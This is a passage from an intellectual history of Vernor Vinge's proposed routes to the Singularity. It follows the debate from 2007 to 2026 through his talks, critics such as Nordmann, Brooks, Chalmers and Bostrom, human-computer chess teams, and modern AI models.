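On 15 February 2007, Vinge spoke about futures without a Singularity at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) warned anyone reading them out of context that he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. His definition allowed for more than one route, since people might "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans.

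Stewart Brand's summary in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) gave a more specific account, in which AIs would drive the transformation and would pass humans "with shocking suddenness" once they could educate themselves. Vinge doubted that they would exterminate humanity, because wise machines would keep people as a backup that could work without massive connectivity. He answered "about four hours" when Brand asked how long AIs might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

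The emphasis on AI may be Brand's, and the four hours may be a joke, but Vinge's notes give the emphasis some support, because in them he treated the failure of AI as a central part of the failure of the Singularity. In the future he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", software fails much as it does in his 1998 scenario, demand for better hardware falls, and most people are not surprised when strong AI never arrives.

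In the talk, Vinge gave the Internet a role that did not depend on a Singularity. He thought that people with hope, information and communication quickly begin to behave more wisely than their elites, and that the Internet would help them do so. This supports his case for wide access, though he thought the peaceful "Golden Age" that might follow was much less plausible than repeated cycles of disaster and recovery.

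### Five routes in *IEEE Spectrum*

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the Singularity, which closed with an essay by Vinge. He stood by his 1993 statement that, barring catastrophe, he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. He expected some combination of five routes, the four from his 1993 essay and Digital Gaia, and he listed AI first. The order is weak evidence of a preference, because he did not present the list as a ranking and his 1993 and 2005 lists also began with AI.

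Vinge was clearer about a hard takeoff. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces, he imagined a research group working through the possible settings of its general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. Unlike the innocent experiment he had mentioned in 2005, this one was deliberate, and it sounds like an AI project. Gizmodo said the Singularity would "probably" be a hard takeoff, but in the quoted passage Vinge defends only the possibility of one.

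Vinge's first reason was Slammer, a computer worm that spread around the world within minutes in 2003 and showed how fast malicious code could move. His second was the comparison between humans and slower animals that he had already used in 1993. Slammer only copied itself, so it is poor evidence of how fast machines could invent things. The comparison with animals is stronger. A thousandfold speed-up (an illustrative figure, not Vinge's) would fit ten years of change into less than four days. But that holds only if the speed of thinking limits the speed of change, which Max More had disputed in 1998.

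### What the sceptics said about each route

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked the habit of extrapolating trends, and one of his examples concerns IA. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute to a computer through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would match speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that sending the bits takes great concentration and is far more tedious than talking. To remove that limit, researchers would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. In 1993 Vinge had hoped to give stroke patients 100 bits per second, which is 150 times the 2006 rate.

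Vinge agreed that using trends for outright forecasts is "asking for embarrassment", and claimed only that some trends raise the possibility of a Singularity. The kind of IA he thought was near also did not need a brain implant. He described a head-up display that combined Internet search with mathematical and modelling software, giving its user "a kind of synthetic intuition". Nordmann's objection does not apply to such a display, and neither does the science writer John Horgan's warning, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), that surgeons must drill through the skull to insert electrodes, risking infection and brain damage. It is unclear, however, whether a good display could make anyone superhuman.

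The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected AI to improve gradually, so that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event". He thought people would merge with their machines before a stand-alone superhuman intelligence appeared, and would always stay ahead of machines by putting the same technology into their own heads and bodies. Brooks treated as certain what Vinge hoped for in 2005. His prediction assumes that any technology that works in a machine will work equally well, and equally soon, in a person.

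Brooks had also suggested that computation might be the wrong way to think about what brains do. Vinge conceded that a profound mistake about the nature of thought could be "a showstopper", but said the relevant research covered much more than formal computation. He preferred to watch which tasks machines could do. Robin Hanson had compared the tasks that only humans can do to land above a rising sea, and Vinge asked whether any of the remaining islands were safe.

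Evidence for the network route was hard to find. Brooks recalled asking Norvig in 2007 whether Google had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. Vinge thought this route was the most likely to leave people arguing over whether the Singularity had happened, since there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman player. That possibility makes Norvig's answer weaker evidence against the route, but it also makes the route very hard to test. Vinge thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because "reality itself would wake up" as something beyond human intelligence and nothing like it.

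An article by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi gives a reason to doubt that Digital Gaia would wake up in the sense of becoming conscious, although they did not discuss Digital Gaia itself. On their theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera sensor with a million independent light detectors scores zero, and systems made of small modules that hardly interact score low. A network of objects that communicate mostly with their neighbours might score low too. But Vinge needed the network only to solve problems at a superhuman level, which the theory doesn't rule out.

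Hanson argued for uploading human brains, a route that was not among Vinge's five. He thought it offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence, according to Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*. He now expected the economy to double every week to month once companies could copy skilled workers cheaply, whereas in 1998 he had allowed two years for a doubling. Vinge had called a faster upload only weakly superhuman, but Hanson's forecast doesn't require anything smarter than a person.

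## 2010 to 2026: group minds, the response of AI researchers, and how the routes fared

In July 2010 Vinge told the audience at a conference on applications of AI that he expected their field to succeed. In his notes, Vinge (2010) kept the range of 2005 to 2030 and listed all the routes from his 2008 essay except biological enhancement. He thought AI researchers would achieve everything optimists had ever hoped for, and that if they didn't, the remaining problems would be "revelations in themselves". The fastest computers had reached petaflops speeds (a million billion calculations per second), in line with Moravec's projection. Vinge saw the clearest progress in the sciences, where computer-run models and Bayesian methods had taken over.

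Vinge was less hopeful about how far people could go. He wrote that for twenty years enthusiasts had concentrated on "human-centered possibilities" such as IA and uploading, which were only part of what was coming. In the network route, the human side is limited to a few billion people, however good their connections, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom". Many people found IA comforting because someone who grows smarter along with the technology might be able to follow what is happening. Vinge thought this might be true if IA came gradually, but he did not expect extreme IA to be especially safe if it came abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded". He called Digital Gaia "a clearcut, credible path to the Singularity".

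Vinge described humans and their near-term enhancements as a kind of first mover, able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. He used to compare the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but now he preferred to compare it to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. If that comparison held, many kinds of mind might arrive within decades, unless the first to arrive blocked the rest.

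### Group minds

By 2012 Vinge was calling networks plus humanity the route that was "most obviously a big win". He now used the term "group mind" for a networked group of people and computers that solves problems its members could not solve alone. He proposed classifying these groups much as a biologist classifies animals, by how they start, how fast they can change their goals, who governs them and how they fail. Brad Templeton, who hosted one of Vinge's talks on group minds, wrote in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds* that Vinge and others had mostly focused on creating AI, and that using elements of AI to combine human thinking might be a more benign route.

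Vinge's main evidence was Wikipedia. Ten years earlier he would have expected vandals to cripple such a project, because breaking things is easier than making them. He also warned that a company running a group from the top down could abuse its members' trust, and that a government encouraging a nationalistic group mind might lose control of its own policies to the group.

He made his fullest case at the Singularity Summit that year. The moderator introduced him as the man who had written about superhuman artificial intelligence, and Vinge then went through four routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) admitted that he used to look down on crowdsourcing. He changed his mind partly because of the number of people available. There were already seven billion "machines" that could pass the Turing test (a test of whether a computer can pass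 for a person in conversation), and hundreds of millions of them were taking part online.

He gave two examples. Foldit, an online game about how proteins fold, identified a few players without biological training who saw the answers better than molecular biologists did. In astronomy, volunteers sorted a database in 100 hours when the organisers had allowed about a year. That speed mostly reflects the number of volunteers, each doing something an ordinary person can do. Foldit is the better example because it revealed a rare ability that nobody knew existed. Both groups worked on a narrow problem that somebody else had set up for them.

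Vinge thought there was a good chance that humans plus the Internet would be the first superhuman intelligence. He did not expect it to wipe out the machines, because people can't resist tinkering with them, and he thought it could safely guide whatever came later because it was "profoundly human". An audience member asked how a crowd would provide that guidance in practice. Vinge said he was tempted not to answer, since the difficulty of the question was itself a reason for wanting something as clever as a group mind. He then suggested that such a group could examine more of what might go wrong and more ways to prevent it.

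Acting on the dangers is harder than listing them, and Vinge did not say how a crowd would do it. Digital Gaia, which he had recommended as credible two years before, now scared him most. He feared that it would make the physical world about as unstable as the financial markets, and he did not know how to fix the instability in either.

His hopes for IA had become more practical. He wanted what he called extreme user interfaces, which would add no bulk to the user and work as quickly as the mental faculty they support. With one, a user could answer questions about films as quickly as from memory. He still described the "ultimate dream" of IA as humans themselves becoming the superhuman intelligence.

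### What AI theorists made of the other routes

Few of the writers who shaped the debate about AI took up Vinge's whole list. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, sorted believers in the Singularity into three schools by what they claimed about change. The "Accelerating Change" school extrapolates trends. The "Intelligence Explosion" school, in which he put Good and himself, expects smarter minds to build still smarter ones. He named only Vinge as an advocate of the "Event Horizon" school, which in its strong form claims that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as smart. Yudkowsky complained that people combined the three schools although their strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099 assumes that smarter minds won't speed it up.

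The classification is useful, but it leaves out most of what Vinge said about routes. Yudkowsky mentions brain-computer interfaces and AI as ways of improving on human intelligence but omits networks and embedded processors. Vinge had also accepted Good's argument in 1993, so he belongs in at least two of the schools. Yudkowsky's label does fit Vinge's view of unpredictability. In 2012 Vinge still maintained that the world after the Singularity would be unintelligible even if a friend could travel there and report back. He recalled that Moravec had made Lorrey's point in 1982, saying that people who enhanced themselves would find the transition smooth and that he intended to be one of them.

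In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave a reason why that ride might be short. He distinguished AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, from AI++, which is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued that getting from human level to AI+ and onwards requires an extendible method, meaning a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Machine learning probably qualifies, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Having children does not obviously qualify, and neither does brain emulation, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

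Enhanced humans could skip the first step. Chalmers was willing to count people with brain implants or sufficiently powerful external technology as AI+ if they were intelligent enough, and he agreed that they might invent better enhancements. But as long as a biological core remains, its speed and architecture may limit the whole system, so he suspected that enhancement would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

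His paper also shows how such a stage could stall. The explosion requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. Gains from better tools could easily shrink like this if the human brain using them stayed the same.

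Vinge would not have objected to much of this. That same year he told AI researchers that biological life "doesn't have legs". But Chalmers gave less weight to the first stage than Vinge, who saw it as the time when people could still influence what followed. They also meant different things by "singularity". Chalmers credited Vinge with the word and cited his dates, but used it for Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge, unlike Chalmers, would have called it a Singularity if humanity and its computers became superhuman together and then improved only slowly.

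Nick Bostrom ranked the routes similarly. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that does not mention Vinge, Bostrom (2009) said that improving individual and collective human intelligence "ought to be vigorously pursued". He expected machines to lead in the longer run, because an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one and a copied machine starts with all its predecessors' knowledge.

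Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, examined the other routes one by one. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the book, summarises its case against brain-computer interfaces. Surgery carries serious health risks, the eyes and ears already take in information at a rate that is hard to beat (the retina alone sends nearly 10 million bits per second), and the rest of the brain would probably be the bottleneck. Bostrom argued that making use of much more information would require upgrading most of the brain, and that anyone who could build such an upgrade could build an AI instead, without surgery. He also doubted that people could download knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

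Like Horgan's warning about surgery, most of these objections apply to implants and not to the head-up display Vinge expected first. Bostrom's point about the retina, if anything, supports the display. The bottleneck in the rest of the brain limits both implants and displays.

Bostrom thought a large connected system of people might become superintelligent, and he named the Internet as a candidate. In a passage quoted by organism.earth, he found it "at least conceivable" that a web rich in computing power could "blaze up with superintelligence" once someone added a last missing ingredient. That would be a hard takeoff, whereas Vinge had expected the network route to be very gentle. Bostrom shared Vinge's view that having several routes makes superintelligence more likely to arrive, but he thought most of them would lead to machine superintelligence.

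Some readers disagreed about whether a mixed system would be a separate route. One commenter in the *SRG 4* discussion argued that a team of humans plus ever better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence, and might even be the way to control AI. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first conceded this but said the AI's abilities would go unused without human initiative. If people contribute only initiative, the combination barely counts as IA, because a person of ordinary ability would be giving orders to something much cleverer.

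Yudkowsky later gave human enhancement a larger role, for reasons of safety. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says that if today's best researchers can't work out how to make AI safe, making humans smarter looks more realistic than relying on an AI to do it. It argues that an AI able to solve the problem would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals worked. Vinge had hoped in 2005 that amplified people could keep watch over a runaway. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to be enhanced before anyone builds the dangerous AI, which requires the kind of ban that Vinge considered futile.

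### Human and computer teams

IA has been tested longest in chess. In 1993 Vinge had asked for tournaments open to teams of people and computers. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew a match 3–3 in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers had removed most of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the computer mattered more than strength at chess.

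That lasted for some years, until chess programs became so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, most games between the best players now end in draws. People can still choose which openings to study and which lines the program should examine longest, but these choices now rarely win games. IA worked best in chess while people and programs had different strengths, before the programs' weaknesses disappeared.

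Experiments in other fields suggest the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to beat the better one when it was the human and to fall short of it when it was the AI. Results were also worse for decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, than for creating something new.

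The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little direct evidence about current models. Many of them also gave people a machine's suggestion and asked them to make the final decision, which is closer to the oracle Vinge disliked in 1993 than to the partnership he wanted. Still, the results are a problem for IA, because adding a person tended to make performance worse on tasks where the machine was the stronger partner, and there are more of those tasks as models improve.

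### Connected devices and online groups

Vinge guessed in 2012 that the world was about 5% of the way to having processors in all its artefacts. Manufacturers have since connected billions of devices, but most of these send data to a company's servers and act on the instructions they receive. The closest thing to Vinge's lost wrench is probably the AirTag, a small tracker that Apple has sold since 2021. Strangers' phones relay its position, and the owner's phone can time radio pulses to find it across a room. This is much of the mechanism Vinge described for localizers, but it involves no intelligence. No network of small devices has solved a hard problem without a central computer to do the computation.

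In his 2010 notes Vinge mentioned Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, in which cloud computing's "big iron" competes with processors spread through everything. So far the big iron has won, since the most capable AI models run in data centres, and smart speakers and cars mostly give people another way to reach them. This could change, because small models already run on phones, but even then the intelligence would have come from an AI project and not from the network of devices.

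Online groups have a better record. Wikipedia has survived vandalism, and no earlier institution produced a reference work of its size in so many languages. Whether this is superhuman intelligence depends on whether breadth of knowledge counts. Wikipedia's editors collectively know more than any individual, but so did the staff of a large university in 1950. A stricter test would require insights that no expert could have reached with the same information, and Foldit came closest to passing it.

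In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted protein structures far more accurately than any earlier method, and the talent of a few Foldit players was no longer the best hope for predicting them. But AlphaFold had learned from a public database of structures that thousands of scientists, working with computers, had determined and deposited over half a century. It could then extend that knowledge faster than they could.

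### Stand-alone AI, and models that fit several routes

Vinge died on 20 March 2024. organism.earth's short biography, *Vernor Vinge*, defines the singularity he made famous as a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intellect, and doesn't mention his other routes. AI's progress since 2010 makes that omission easy to understand. That year, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, singly or in large teams, and regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research.

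This is far ahead of anything the other routes have produced. It may still fall short of Vinge's 2010 definition, creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", because the models that prove theorems also get everyday facts wrong. Vinge's range has four years left.

Stand-alone AI may not deserve all the credit. Language models learned mainly from text that people had written, much of it for one another on the Internet, so the network route supplied much of their training material. Teams of agents that divide a job and then disband resemble the shifting minds Vinge imagined in 1996 more than his prisoner in a locked house. A researcher who uses a model to run ten experiments instead of one is practising IA, regardless of what the model could do alone.

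One way to sort this out is to ask which parts would still work without the others. A trained model would go on solving problems if all of Wikipedia's editors resigned, so it is not a group mind in the sense that Wikipedia is. A team of agents made from copies of one model has little in common with billions of simple processors, because each agent is already highly capable. By this test, the models are stand-alone AI, although they learned much from the network. The researchers' role is harder to classify. If they choose the questions and catch the errors, the laboratory as a whole is an amplified group of people. As the models take over those jobs, the laboratory gradually becomes Good's machine that designs better machines, and there may be no clear point at which it changes.

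Vinge's hope that humans plus the Internet would move first was therefore half fulfilled. Networked humanity came first, and the models could not have learned what they did without its writing. But Vinge wanted the first mover to guide the others. That would have required the people who wrote the text to have a say in how developers used it, and most of them never knew they were contributing to an AI project.
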